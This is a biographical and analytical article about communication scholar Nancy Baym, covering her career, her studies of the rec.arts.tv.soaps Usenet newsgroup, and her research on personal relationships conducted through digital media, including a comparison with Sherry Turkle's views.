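# Nancy Baym: Career and Work of a Communication Scholar

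## Who Nancy Baym is: education, posts and honors

Nancy Baym is an American communication scholar who studies how people use new communication technologies in their relationships. She began this research in 1991, before the web was widely used. Microsoft Research credits her with some of the first articles on online communities, which are groups that develop shared norms, ways of speaking and relationships mainly through online messages. Her later books cover personal relationships in digital media, musicians and their audiences, and the history of Twitter. She taught at Wayne State University in Detroit and at the University of Kansas before joining Microsoft Research New England, the company's laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2012. She co-founded the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international scholarly society, and served as its second president.

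The social media researcher danah boyd, who had spent three years bringing social scientists into the Cambridge laboratory, announced Baym's hiring in the Social Media Collective's *Nancy Baym, Kate Crawford, Mary L. Gray to Join Microsoft Research* (2012). She wrote that Baym's research on relationships, fans and online groups had "helped define the field of internet studies". Because boyd was welcoming a friend as a new colleague, her praise should carry less weight than the career prize Baym received from her own discipline seven years later.

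### Education

Baym earned a B.A. in journalism and mass communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1986. As a student she followed her favorite bands around the country. On a spring break trip to Nashville, she and her roommate gave Alex Chilton, of the 1970s band Big Star, a ride to Memphis. "We realized how human he was," she recalled in *Nancy Baym* (2019), a profile in the university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin. She first published research on music fans about two decades after these trips.

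Baym did her graduate work close to home, at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign; Microsoft (2014) gives Urbana as her hometown. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Social Mediator* dates her M.A. to 1988 and her Ph.D. to 1994. Both degrees were in speech communication. By July 1993 she was also teaching in the department, and the manuscript of *Interpreting Soap Operas and Creating Community* (1993), her first article on an online group, lists her as a Visiting Teaching Associate. Her dissertation was about the same group, a discussion forum for soap opera fans. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nancy Baym*, a profile at Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, describes it as the first Ph.D. dissertation on online community, and the Illinois alumni association makes the same claim. Such profiles usually rely on information from their subject, so the two claims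 are probably not independent.

Illinois, like many American universities at the time, used the name "speech communication" for the field that most departments now call communication studies or communication. Its scholars study how people create meaning and relationships through talk and media. The older name reflects the field's origins in teaching rhetoric and public speaking.

By the 1980s the field had two specialties relevant to Baym's career. Interpersonal communication covered talk between two or a few people who could answer one another. Its researchers might ask how strangers become friends or how couples handle a quarrel. Mass communication covered newspapers, film, radio and television, where one organization sends the same message to a very large audience of people who mostly do not know one another and cannot easily reply. Much of this specialty had grown up beside schools of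 journalism, and its researchers were more likely to study the content of messages and their effects on audiences. The two groups often worked in separate departments, with separate journals and courses. Baym's degrees spanned both specialties, since she went from a journalism and mass communication program to a speech communication one.

The split made practical sense while the technologies were separate. A telephone connected two people who both spoke and listened, while television reached millions who only watched. Viewers' conversations about a program fell between the specialties. Some scholars had begun to study fans as groups by the time Baym wrote her dissertation, and she drew on their work. But viewers' conversations were hard to observe because most took place in living rooms and at work and left no record.

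### The Twin Peaks newsgroup

Baym came to the internet through a television show. *Twin Peaks*, David Lynch and Mark Frost's series about the murder of high school student Laura Palmer, premiered on April 8, 1990. During the first season, Baym learned that people were having a lively discussion about who killed Laura on "this newfangled thing called the internet", according to *Nancy Baym Bio*, the author page of her later blog, Online Fandom.

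The discussion took place on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups, or newsgroups, whose messages passed from computer to computer. Few viewers could have joined it. Lost in the Movies' *Online commentary from the original alt.tv.twinpeaks Usenet newsgroup (1990-93)* (2014) notes that the average viewer had no online access either at the premiere or when the series revealed the killer that November. Those who did have access used it intensively. Quartz reports that after a dream sequence in the third episode, Usenet readers puzzled over the line "But sometimes, my arms bend back." One of them predicted in April 1990 that "People will be analyzing THAT one for a week." Because the mystery unfolded weekly, viewers had a reason to compare theories between episodes, and their posts were preserved on Usenet.

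(The two accounts disagree on the name of the newsgroup. Baym's biography has rec.arts.tv.twinpeaks and Lost in the Movies has alt.tv.twinpeaks. She may have been thinking of rec.arts.tv.soaps, the group she went on to study.)

Online fandom existed long before Baym studied it. In an interview with Kyle Bylin for the music business site Hypebot, *Nancy Baym of Online Fandom (Part 1)* (2009), she traced it to SF-Lovers, a mailing list on which the internet's early developers discussed science fiction in the early 1970s. Many of those developers also followed the Grateful Dead and soon organized online around the band. In 1991, however, it was new for a communication researcher to study such groups. According to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Nancy K. Baym*, she still had to explain then that people used networked computers for conversation. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast interview,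 she said that observations that passed for insight in 1991 would be "practically laughable now". Most people had not expected the technology to be socially useful.

She was studying computer-mediated communication (CMC), which is communication between people through networked computers. Newsgroups, a form of CMC, fitted neither of the old specialties. One message could reach thousands of strangers, as a broadcast does, but any of them could answer it, and people who kept answering came to know one another.

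Writing for folklorists, Baym (1993) asked whether a computer-mediated group could count as a folk group. Such a group looked odd by older standards because its members live in different countries, read and write at different times, and may never meet or hear each other's voices. Later definitions of a folk group, she noted, do not require people to meet. The folklorist Alan Dundes had asked only for "at least one common factor" and some traditions that the group calls its own, and the linguistic anthropologist Dell Hymes for shared rules about how to conduct and interpret speech. From the start, members of a computer-mediated group share a topic, the system that links them, and the messages that pass between them. In her dissertation, Baym examined whether these grow into traditions and rules of speech.

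Her training in both mass and interpersonal communication helped here. A researcher schooled only in mass communication might have treated the newsgroup as a convenient sample of audience reactions, while one schooled only in interpersonal communication might have had little to say about the program that got these people talking. Illinois's catalog entry for Baym's dissertation, *Communication, interpretation, and relationship* (1994), includes "Speech Communication", "Mass Communication" and "Computer Science" among its keywords. The dissertation's opening chapters move from how soap operas engage their viewers to how the viewers engage one another. Years later, she was still working across both fields. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), she argued that winning over fans had stopped being a task for mass communication and had become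 one of "interpersonal relationship formation". That claim overstates the change, since record labels and television networks went on broadcasting to very large audiences, but it accurately describes where she thought the interesting questions had moved.

### Academic posts

Baym began her faculty career as an assistant professor at Wayne State. She moved to the Department of Communication Studies at Kansas in 1999. That date follows from her January 2012 post on the blog Online Fandom, *Big Announcement*, in which she counted 13 years at Kansas.

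Her rank at Kansas is less certain than her dates there. She was an associate professor by August 2005, when the university gave her a Kemper Award, a $5,000 teaching prize, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *More Kemper Awards handed out at KU*. She was still an associate professor in March 2009, when Bylin interviewed her. The Lawrence Journal-World's *KU grants tenure, promotions to more than 50 'excellent' faculty members* (April 2010) does not list her among the thirteen new full professors.

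After that the sources conflict. In Microsoft Research's *Communities, Relationships and Industries* (2011), a talk dated November 2011, the abstract gives her title as "Professor of Communication Studies", but the speaker's biography printed with it has "Associate Professor". The biography also describes her 2010 book as just released, so it is probably an older text. The Berkman Klein Center also describes her as "a Professor" before she went to Microsoft, but Americans use that word loosely for every rank. The Lawrence Journal-World, for example, introduced that day's six Kemper winners as "professors", though one was an assistant professor. If the 2011 abstract used the title strictly, Kansas promoted her between the spring of 2010 and November 2011. No promotion notice has been found to confirm this.

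The subjects of her papers changed in these years as she moved. In Baym's *Papers*, the list she keeps on her website, nearly everything from 1993 to 1998 is about the soap opera newsgroup or similar online groups. Work on personal relationships across different media begins in 2001, two years after she arrived at Kansas, and studies of music fans and the music industry follow from 2007. She also served on the editorial boards of several of the field's main journals, including *New Media & Society* and *The Information Society*, and was a part-time consulting researcher with the Convergence Culture Consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

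Baym had made several long visits to the Microsoft laboratory before she accepted a post there as Principal Researcher. During one of them, in 2010, she started a project of interviews with musicians. When she announced the move on Online Fandom, she told readers that she would keep publishing in the same journals and attending the same conferences.

### Honors

In 2019 the International Communication Association (ICA) gave Baym the Frederick Williams Prize for Contributions to the Study of Communication Technology, which recognizes the "major contributions and cumulative achievements" of senior scholars (Microsoft Research, *News & features*). Williams (1933–2010) was a president of the ICA and the founding dean of the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Southern California (UC Santa Barbara, 2017). The ICA's Communication and Technology Division awards the prize each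 year, and other winners include Ronald E. Rice of UC Santa Barbara and S. Shyam Sundar (Penn State, *S. Shyam Sundar earns ICA's Frederick Williams Prize*). Baym could not attend the 2019 conference and sent her thanks by video (Microsoft Research, *Nancy Baym on winning the Frederick Williams Prize*).

The same year, the IT Faculty of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden awarded Baym an honorary doctorate, with the ceremony set for October 18, 2019. In the university's announcement, *Nancy Baym, Microsoft Research, has been appointed honorary doctor*, the faculty cited her pioneering work since the early 1990s on how new technologies affect communication and everyday practices. Ylva Hård af Segerstad, an associate professor of applied IT there, proposed her for the award. The two had met at an AoIR conference in Minneapolis and stayed in touch at later ones. Hård af Segerstad had the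 idea after they discussed working together at the Montreal conference, and she said openly that her department hoped for closer collaboration. Baym had also interviewed several Swedish musicians for her research and, between 2007 and 2011, published three articles on Sweden's independent music scene and its fans.

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) had already renamed its annual book prize after her in 2014, in recognition of what its *Nancy Baym Annual Book Award* describes as her "generous and various contributions" to the society.

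The table lists her degrees, posts, books and honors by date. *Internet Inquiry* appears under 2009, the year the Berkman Klein Center gives, although Microsoft Research dates it to 2010.

| Year | Degree, post, book or honor |
|---|---|
| 1986 | B.A., journalism and mass communication, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| 1988 | M.A., speech communication, University of Illinois |
| 1994 | Ph.D., speech communication, University of Illinois |
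| Before 1999 | Assistant professor, Wayne State University |
| 1999 | Joins the University of Kansas (associate professor by 2005) |
| 2000 | *Tune In, Log On: Soaps, Fandom and Online Community* |
| 2005 | Kemper Award for teaching, University of Kansas |
| 2009 | *Internet Inquiry: Conversations About Method*, edited with Annette Markham |
| 2010 | *Personal Connections in the Digital Age* (second edition 2014) |
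| 2012 | Principal Researcher, Microsoft Research New England |
| 2014 | AoIR renames its annual book award for her |
| 2018 | *Playing to the Crowd: Musicians, Audiences, and the Intimate Work of Connection* |
| 2019 | Frederick Williams Prize, International Communication Association |
| 2019 | Honorary doctorate, IT Faculty, University of Gothenburg |
| 2020 | *Twitter: A Biography*, with Jean Burgess |

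## Online community: the soap opera newsgroup studies

Baym wrote her dissertation about rec.arts.tv.soaps, a Usenet newsgroup devoted to American daytime soap operas. Its members called it r.a.t.s. In the dissertation's abstract, Baym asked how they made a coherent group in a setting with "neither places nor faces". Three chapters covered earlier work on soap operas, fans and culture. The other four covered the newsgroup's overall organization, its types of message, how members agreed and disagreed, and their humor. She also published articles on the last three subjects between 1993 and 1996.

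The University of Illinois Alumni Association calls Baym's dissertation the first on online community but offers no evidence, such as a search of dissertation records. Baym was certainly early. She finished her first article in July 1993, the year Howard Rheingold's book *The Virtual Community* came out. The sociologist Willem de Koster writes in *Contesting Community Online* (2010) that the idea of virtual community has been central to internet research ever since. But Baym's own bibliographies include two works from 1991, a description of an electronic meeting group and Elizabeth Reid's manuscript on Internet Relay Chat, a system for live typed conversation. So she was not the first to study an online group in this way, though she may have been the first to earn a doctorate for it.

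### Why text seemed a poor basis for community

Much of the research on computer-mediated communication suggested that groups like r.a.t.s. should not develop. Text lacks the cues of face-to-face conversation, such as the wink or tone of voice that shows a remark is a joke, and the faces and voices that show who is speaking. Sara Kiesler, Jane Siegel and Timothy McGuire had developed this argument in a 1984 study, and scholars came to call it the "cues-filtered-out" view. Some went further, arguing that people who communicate by computer inevitably become anonymous to each other. If so, newsgroup users could exchange information about soap operas but would remain strangers.

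Baym's main objection, made in *The Performance of Humor in Computer-Mediated Communication* (1995), was that many of these scholars had generalized from first encounters. People who write to the same group for months find substitutes for the missing signals. On r.a.t.s. they typed smiley faces, stretched their vowels, put "sigh" between asterisks, and used capitals for emphasis, as in one member's description of an engagement ring as a "BOULDER of a diamond". Regular posters also became recognizable by their signatures, page layouts and prose. Kiesler evidently thought the argument was worth considering, since she included a shortened version of Baym's 1993 article in *Culture of the Internet*, a collection she edited in 1997.

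Baym drew on theories that treat culture as something people make through routine activity. Members of r.a.t.s. labeled their messages in agreed ways, quoted and thanked each other, and repeated old jokes. Newcomers learned these practices, and established members corrected people who ignored them. She argued that these habits made the newsgroup a community with its own traditions rather than just a collection of messages.

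### What the software supplied

Usenet's design made some of these habits possible. When a member replied to a message, the software could copy the original into the reply, mark each copied line with a ">" and add the first writer's name and address. The replier then cut the quotation down to the relevant lines and wrote underneath. Messages reached different computers at different times, and most sites kept them for only a few days or weeks, so a reader might see a reply but not the original. The quotation let the reader follow the reply and see who had said what.

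Each message began with a header that listed the sender, the time and the subject. Readers used it to look for favorite writers or skip tiresome ones. They could also set up a "kill file", which hid every message whose subject line contained a chosen word.

A member who also knew the soap opera group on Prodigy, a commercial online service, told Baym in December 1991 that users there could not quote earlier posts and so had trouble keeping a discussion going. One person's comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the argument. The software cannot explain everything, though, because most other newsgroups had the same tools, and in many of them people traded insults over minor disagreements.

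### The 1993 study: how a group makes its rules

Baym had read r.a.t.s. daily and posted regularly for a year before she began to write about it. She was a longtime soap fan and had been "thrilled" to find the group. For the study that became her first article, she saved every message posted in October 1991 and collected others until January 1993. She also posted a set of open-ended questions, which 18 members answered, and corresponded by email with ten others. She told the group about the project in two notices and offered to leave out anyone who objected, but nobody did. She wrote that members treated her more as an ambassador than as a researcher. That trust helped her understand jokes and rules that an outsider might have missed, but it also gave her a stake in describing the group favorably.

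That October, 492 people posted. From the headers, Baym identified 60 percent as women and 20 percent as men, while the remaining addresses were ambiguous. Assuming the ambiguous cases split proportionately, she estimated that about 72 percent of all posters were women, though applying the same three-to-one ratio would give 75 percent. Either way, r.a.t.s. differed from most of Usenet, where men dominated the discussion.

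Participation was uneven. Forty-five people, or 9 percent of the posters, sent 44 percent of the messages, while the 187 people who posted only once sent 9 percent. The most active members tended to stay active. Baym concluded that they played a large part in shaping the group's traditions. They wrote so many of the messages, and their names were so familiar, that the norms in their posts carried extra weight.

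She then sorted two weeks of discussion about the soap opera *All My Children* into seven genres. Members marked six of these genres with a word or abbreviation in the subject line.

| Genre | What the post did | Opening posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Set quiz questions about the show's past | 1 | 1 |
| Unlurkings | Introduced someone who had only been reading | 2 | 5 |
| Sightings | Reported seeing a soap actor elsewhere | 7 | 7 |
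| Spoilers | Revealed coming events in the story | 9 | 23 |
| Updates | Retold a day's episode in detail | 12 | 50 |
| Tangents | Left the subject of soap operas | 30 | not counted separately |
| New threads (unmarked) | Raised a new topic about the show | 43 | 190 |

New threads and their replies made up 61 percent of the 380 posts. Members used them to judge the show, guess what would happen next and compare interpretations. Baym thought it significant that nobody labeled this kind of talk. People label what is out of the ordinary, so the missing label suggested that interpreting the show together was the group's main activity.

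One such rule, the tangent label, arose after traffic on r.a.t.s. grew quickly in the fall of 1991. Many members read the group at work, and some who barely had time for posts about the soaps complained about having to get through other messages. Someone suggested putting "TAN" in the subject line of off-topic posts, as other newsgroups already did, and members adopted the idea almost at once, with little discussion. Members could then digress as much as they liked, because anyone who wanted only soap opera posts could filter the tangents out.

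They used this freedom to talk about cats, birthdays, beer, bad dates, and whether to change their names when they married. One member told Baym that because of the tangents, other posters no longer seemed like "faceless people on the other side of the country". The label was meant to save time, but it also let members get to know each other. Nobody in authority had imposed it, and r.a.t.s. had no moderator who could have.

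### The 1995 study: what jokes did for the group

Baym's survey respondents repeatedly told her that they liked funny posts best. She published her study of this humor in 1995, when she was teaching at Wayne State. She had collected 32,308 messages over ten months of 1992, or 92 percent of everything posted in that time. This was too much to analyze closely, so she followed a single storyline from the first rumors to the last mention.

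The storyline was about Carter Jones, a charming wife-beater who came to the fictional town of Pine Valley to take revenge on his ex-wife. It was an awkward subject for comedy. Many members liked the actor but found the violence against women upsetting. Baym chose the storyline partly for that reason, and partly because Carter arrived and left within the ten months she studied, so she had the whole discussion.

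The storyline came up in 524 messages. Baym found at least one funny element in 27 percent of them, and 41 percent of the 128 people who took part were funny at least once. Three-quarters of the humorous posts criticized something, such as the plot, the characters, the writing or the props. She identified humor using responses that recognized a joke, typographical signs of one, and her own sense of humor as a member of the group. Her familiarity with the group was useful because many jokes would have meant nothing to a stranger. But she reported no second coder, so the percentages depend on one person's judgment.

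Baym explained the group's jokes by distinguishing two ways of watching a soap opera. In a close reading, viewers accept the story and care about the characters. In a distant reading, they see a program made by writers with deadlines and a limited budget. Fans do both at once, and much of the group's humor came from suddenly switching between them.

A member named Margie, for example, wrote a regular update on the Thursday episodes. In one episode, Carter frightens his former wife with a dead bird that recalls her lost parakeet, Ursula. Margie recounted the scene suspensefully, then added in parentheses that the bird was a "very unrealistic prop". Later in the same update, she asked whether the policeman Trevor needed a clue "AGAIN". To get this joke, a reader had to remember an earlier storyline in which Trevor failed for months to notice that his wife was at the bottom of a well and her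 sister had taken her place.

Jokes like these built solidarity because they depended on a shared past. Margie assumed that her readers knew the show, understood how soap operas work and remembered the group's earlier discussions. The jokes also gave members a common opponent, the show's writers. When a plot became too silly, members reminded each other "IOAS", for "It's Only A Soap". They were admitting that the show was absurd and that they all cared about it anyway.

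The same jokes made individuals stand out. Margie wrote the longest posts in the group and made fun of her own phrasing. Another updater, Lyle, opened his reports with a copyright sign, an invented sponsor and a ranking of the day's storylines, and gave the characters rude nicknames. Survey respondents remembered him by name. He had become well known for his wit, though he disclosed little about his life and the medium supposedly made people anonymous.

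Baym also looked for statistical evidence of this double role. Sixty percent of the humor on the Carter storyline came in replies to other posts, compared with 72 percent of r.a.t.s. posts in general. She suggested tentatively that the high share of replies showed humor connecting people, while the 12-point gap showed it setting individuals apart. The second inference is doubtful because 21 percent of the humor came in updates, which open discussions. If that figure refers to humorous posts, about three-quarters of the other humorous posts were replies, and the gap disappears. Her close readings of Margie and Lyle are better evidence.

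The survey evidence is also smaller than it looks. Baym received 51 replies to two sets of questions and warned that they could not represent the whole group. Some were not new, since both articles quote the same answer from December 1, 1991. She also did not explore the conflict around Lyle, a promising subject. He was a Black man in a group made up mainly of white women, and one of the few *All My Children* regulars with vocal critics. Baym acknowledged that race and gender might be part of the conflict but said that the article had no room to treat them properly. It therefore covers how humor united people much more fully than how it might have divided them.

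### *Tune In, Log On* and the growth of the group

Baym brought her newsgroup research together in a book, *Tune In, Log On* (2000), and added to what she had published in the articles. Much had been written about the hostility women met online, and she presented r.a.t.s. as proof that women could build a successful online community and still welcome men. She also examined whether the group's social structure had survived the enormous growth of the internet.

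Figures in her articles indicate the pressure from rising message traffic. The group received about 2,000 messages in October 1991, an estimate based on the 187 messages from one-time posters, which made up 9 percent of the total. The monthly average was about 3,500 in 1992. By 1994 members were exchanging as many as 10,000 messages a month, and r.a.t.s. split into separate groups by television network. In the same year as the book, Baym published a chapter in German whose title translates as "From Home Village to Big-City Jungle: The Urbanization of the Online Community".

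The split was less of a break than it sounds. In 1993 she had already described r.a.t.s. as almost a dozen subgroups, one for each soap opera, with few members in common. The newsgroup's *Monthly FAQ (Frequently Asked Questions) Part 1/4* (2002) also still included old rules on subject lines and kill files, and it went to the ABC, CBS and miscellaneous groups. This shows only that the rules were still in circulation, because a computer program posted the document automatically and no one had revised it since June 1999.

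The sociologist Anthony Giddens reprinted an excerpt from the book in an introductory reader in 2001, and a textbook on gender, race and class in the media included a shortened chapter the next year. *Books*, a page on Baym's website, links to two early reviews and her response under April 2001. In *Identity and the internet*, Ott (2002) reviewed the book for *The Review of Communication* as part of the scholarship on "cybercommunity". Baym still considers the book a useful answer to people who think everything online is new, because the basic dynamics were in place well before the web.

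### Is "community" the right word?

R.a.t.s. was a favorable place to look for a community, and Baym called it atypical and particularly successful. Just over half of its posters had access through universities and another 30 percent worked for computer companies, so most were probably at ease with both writing and computers. Her message counts also leave out lurkers, who read without posting. She had good evidence that a text-only group could become a community but much less evidence of how often this happened, and she never claimed that most newsgroups were like this one.

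Other scholars doubted whether the word "community" fit even the successful online groups. In an early prediction recorded by Elon University, the communication scholar Jan Fernback argued that members of a real community have to face and resolve their conflicts. In an online group, she suspected, an unhappy member could quit with no more effort than a viewer needs to switch television channels.

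A 1991 conflict on r.a.t.s. tests this claim. A newcomer to the *Days of Our Lives* discussion, who had inside information about the show, complained that a clique of well-known members was shutting him out, and a heated argument followed. On December 31 a longtime member posted a long appeal for courtesy, asking people to criticize opinions without attacking those who held them. She admitted that she had kept quiet for months, partly to stay out of the fight. Fernback was right that withdrawing was easy, but this member came back and tried to repair the group, whereas people rarely try to repair a television channel they have stopped watching. No one knows how many others left for good, since people who stop posting leave no messages to count.

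A different objection is that the word "community" suggests the wrong structure. *Online Communities*, a historical review of the debate, proposes thinking about networks instead, because the internet differs materially from the settings in which traditional communities formed. The idea of a network fits some of Baym's findings, especially the dozen subgroups with little overlap. It fits her best evidence less well, because a network describes who is connected to whom, while members of r.a.t.s. also had rules, running jokes and a sense of how people ought to behave.

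By 2007, de Koster reports, Fernback had come to think that researchers should stop asking "whether or not cybercommunity is or isn't real community" and find out what online relationships mean to the people in them. De Koster did this with a Dutch forum for gay people from orthodox Protestant backgrounds. In 15 long interviews he found two different attitudes. Members who faced rejection in daily life treated the forum as a refuge and felt a strong sense of community there. Those with more practical concerns used it as a springboard to a better life offline.

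Baym had asked members of r.a.t.s. what the group meant to them, and their answers varied in a similar way. One woman rarely watched her two soaps and liked the summaries best, because they were her only way to keep up. Others turned to the group for support after a robbery or a divorce. Baym mainly looked for what members had in common, so she did not pursue these differences as de Koster later did. She did keep the word "community". Ellcessor (2011), reviewing Baym's 2010 book in *Personal Connections in the Digital Age, by Nancy Baym*, writes that Baym defended the word by naming five qualities that online groups can share, and took some of her examples from the soap opera fans.

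## Personal relationships through media, and internet research as a field

The members of r.a.t.s. had met as strangers, but at Kansas Baym turned to people who already knew each other, such as friends, couples and families. She studied what happened as more of their talk passed through phones and computers. She had taught courses on communication and new technology since 1994, and she explained in the 2018 Microsoft Research podcast that one of them grew into *Personal Connections in the Digital Age* (2010). The second edition has a 2015 copyright date, though some lists give 2014. The book's opening chapters contain much of its argument. Dvalishvili reprints them in *Media Digital Literacy* for master's students in Tbilisi.

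### The argument of *Personal Connections*

Baym starts from history, arguing that people greet each new medium with much the same hopes and fears. The fears center on a suspicion that relationships carried on through the medium are not real. Socrates objected that writing would give pupils "only the semblance of truth". Early critics of the telephone feared that it could sustain "only a semblance" of real relations. Others complained that ordinary New Yorkers were calling the mayor simply because they could.

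Some of Baym's evidence comes from the advice columns "Ann Landers" and "Dear Abby". In 1998 Landers warned that the internet might become the "principal home-wrecker of the next century". Many readers disagreed. One had told her in 1996 that she would have distrusted the telephone too in the 1880s. By 1999 Landers had conceded that the internet had more to offer than she had thought. When a reader wrote in 2004 about a fiancé who had placed an ad on a dating site, the reply dealt with his character and never mentioned the internet. Scholars call it domestication when a technology becomes so ordinary that people stop treating it as a cause.

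Earlier false alarms do not prove that the next one is false, and Baym writes that such concerns "should not be dismissed". She uses the history to ask whether a fear is really about the technology. Her main example is the fear of online sexual predators, which she considers a moral panic, in which people attach a wider anxiety to a convenient target. She cites Cassell and Cramer, who analyzed US federal data and found that crimes against 12- to 17-year-olds fell by between 46 and 69 percent after 1993–95, while millions of young people were going online. This decline is hard to reconcile with an internet crime wave, but it cannot show how many crimes the internet contributed to, because many other things changed in those years.

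Her second premise is that online life is not a separate place. She calls cyberspace a "myth" because people use the internet in the middle of lives they already lead. In 1990, she messaged someone almost daily to say that dinner was ready, because his modem was tying up the phone line. She used Talk, a program that split the screen between two people typing.

In Baym's view, a medium has no single effect. She rejects technological determinism, the view that machines by their nature change people, and also the opposite view that only social forces matter. She prefers the "social shaping" approach, in which a technology makes some uses easier, while people, prices and rules influence which uses catch on. Her example is texting, which was already common in Asia and Europe when she mentioned it to her American students. Most stared blankly, although they had phones in their pockets. Around 2005,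 US phone companies made texting cheap, and soon some students were texting under their desks instead of listening to her.

To compare media, Baym's book uses seven features:

- interactivity: how far people can respond to each other
- temporal structure: whether they do so live or after a delay
- social cues: how much they can see, hear and know of each other and the setting
- storage: whether messages last
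- replicability: how easily people can copy them
- reach: how large an audience they can have
- mobility: whether people can use the medium anywhere

Email and video calls differ in several of these ways. A study that counts only hours online therefore treats banking, viewing pornography and messaging a parent as a single cause.

This position's weakness is that "it depends" is hard to prove wrong. Baym tells readers who want simple answers that they will be disappointed. But her surveys did test a more definite idea, that the kind of relationship matters more than the medium.

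### The funhouse mirror and the tightrope

Baym compares the internet to a funhouse mirror, which makes some things huge and others small but reflects only what already existed. On the Microsoft Research podcast, she used the comparison to advise young researchers, who she said often get excited about something on a new platform that looks a lot like what people did on another one in 1992. When the University of Illinois Alumni Association profiled her in 2020, she still considered it the best metaphor. The metaphor understates some changes. Her own book credits the telegraph with first making real-time communication across long distances possible.

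One old pattern Baym sees is dialectic tension, a constant pull between two valid but opposed wants. Friends want to be part of each other's lives, but they also want to make their own decisions in peace. Neither want goes away, so people keep adjusting. Mobile phones sharpen this tension because a person who can reach friends at any hour can also expect to have to reply to them at any hour.

Baym thinks that many communication technologies favor the side of the tension toward openness and sharing. She asked how designers could help people draw boundaries, or, in her image, make the tightrope thicker. She did not propose a design, and one of her examples suggests why the problem is difficult. Some parents post daily reports of a small child's temperature. Baym finds this too much information, but a grandmother may want it, so software that evaluated the post by its content alone would not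 suit them both.

### What the relationship surveys found

Baym published the first of these surveys, *Social Interactions across Media* (2004), with Yan Bing Zhang and Mei-Chen Lin. In one of its two parts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Study: Internet not an anti-social tool*, 51 Kansas students logged their significant social interactions for three to five days. Of the 851 interactions they recorded, 64 percent were face to face, 18 percent by phone and 16 percent on the internet. A log like this depends less on memory than a questionnaire does, but the sample was small and came from one university.

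The second part covered 496 students. The newspaper reported that most of them found internet communication "vastly inferior", but Baym, Zhang and colleagues (2007) gave a much milder summary in *Relational quality and media use in interpersonal relationships*. Students rated their most recent significant interaction, and those on the internet came out only slightly lower in quality than phone calls and face-to-face conversations. The type of relationship made far more difference than the medium. Both reports could be right, because people can look down on a medium and still be content with their last conversation on it. When Baym asked people in a 2002 survey to compare the media in general, one called the internet "much too impersonal" for feelings.

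The 2007 article also used 496 students, probably the same ones, so the two results should not count as independent. The researchers randomly gave each student one of 12 versions of a questionnaire, each pairing one of four types of relationship with one of three media. Students thought of a person who fit their version and estimated what share of all their communication with that person took place face to face, by phone and online. They then rated the relationship from 1 to 5 for satisfaction and closeness.

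| Relationship | Satisfaction | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | 3.66 | 2.58 |
| Friend | 4.30 | 3.52 |
| Romantic partner | 4.27 | 3.79 |
| Family member | 4.47 | 3.66 |

(The article says that friendships were significantly more satisfying than romances. Averages of 4.30 and 4.27 are too close for that in groups of about 120, so there is probably an error in the figures or in the claim.)

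The type of relationship and the sexes of the two people explained about 14 percent of the variation in satisfaction and 23 percent of the variation in closeness. Adding the share of communication that took place through each of the three media explained only about one percentage point more of each, which could easily be chance. The survey provided no evidence that relationships carried on largely online were less satisfying or less close than those carried on in person.

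Baym put this more strongly in *Interpersonal media use and relational quality*, a post on her blog, Online Fandom: "Media choice just didn't matter." She added that using more media seemed to help, whichever ones people combined. But the study could have missed a small effect, and its sample included only people who socialized online.

An earlier diary study by Cummings, Butler and Kraut (2000) had suggested otherwise. The students in the study rated email as less useful than phone calls or meetings for keeping up a relationship, and email was a poorer predictor of "strong" relationships. Baym and colleagues objected that this measure of strength counted favors and advice, so a pleasant friendship that involved neither would score low. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the students' lower rating of email.

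Self-reports are good evidence of whether people are satisfied with a friendship, because nobody else can know, but they are weaker evidence of what people do. In the 2007 study, 88 of the 496 students gave shares that added up to more than 100 percent, and the researchers had to leave them out of the media analysis. A single survey also cannot show whether media habits affect a relationship or the reverse. The students came from communication courses and took part for credit or to meet a requirement, and the researchers warned that they might be atypical. Baym knew these limits well, and the list of papers on Baym's website includes a 2005 chapter on close relationships subtitled "Revealing what surveys obscure".

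*Calling and texting (too much)* (Hall and Baym, published online in 2011 and in print in 2012) later applied dialectical theory to mobile phone use in close friendships. Friends who used their phones more to keep up the friendship came to expect more such contact. These expectations were associated with greater dependence on each other, which made friends more satisfied, but also with overdependence, which made them less satisfied. Feeling trapped, or guilty about not answering, was also associated with dissatisfaction. In a survey that reported only the overall link between phone use and satisfaction, these opposing effects could partly cancel out, so the phone would seem to make little difference. That may be one reason the 2007 survey found so little, though that survey did not measure dependence or guilt.

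### Sherry Turkle and the decline of conversation

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much more worried about phones. In *Alone Together* (2011) and *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), she argues that people with devices at hand are only half present to each other and avoid the risks of live conversation by sending messages they can edit. She fears that children who grow up this way get too little practice in talking and empathy.

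Baym's book acknowledges that people drift away into their phones, citing *Alone Together* and describing a dinner partner absorbed in a call. But she disputes the conclusion that children are losing the ability to converse. "Everybody's convinced" of this, she told the University of Illinois Alumni Association, but "the empirical evidence just doesn't support that".

Experiments provide some of the best support for Turkle. Sherman and colleagues (2013) found that pairs of friends felt significantly less close when they used instant messages than when they talked in person. UT Austin's *Phone calls create stronger bonds than text based communications* describes a later experiment in which 200 people predicted how it would feel to get back in touch with an old friend. They expected a phone call to bring them closer but preferred email because they thought calling would be awkward. The researchers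 then assigned each person to call or write. Callers formed a stronger bond than those who wrote and felt no more awkward. This fits Turkle's account closely, since people preferred the edited message out of a mistaken fear.

Some details of these experiments fit Baym's views better. In the experiment by Sherman and colleagues, friends who typed laughter, emoticons and extra capitals felt closer than those who did not, and Baym had described the same habits on r.a.t.s. two decades earlier. The medium that did best in the Texas experiment was also a telephone, so the important difference there seems to be between voice and text, which is a matter of social cues. The word "devices" is too broad to describe that difference.

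The experiments and the surveys also address different questions. The experiments compare one conversation with another, but most friends both text and meet in person, so texting would erode conversation only if it replaced some of those meetings. A study of first-year students, *Academic and Social Outcomes of Electronic Media Use Among University Students*, used time diaries and found that students who used social networks and cell phones more also spent more time with people face to face, although heavier use of electronic media was associated with lower grades. Sociable students may socialize more both through media and in person, so the finding does not prove that phones bring people together, but it is evidence against the idea that they generally keep people apart.

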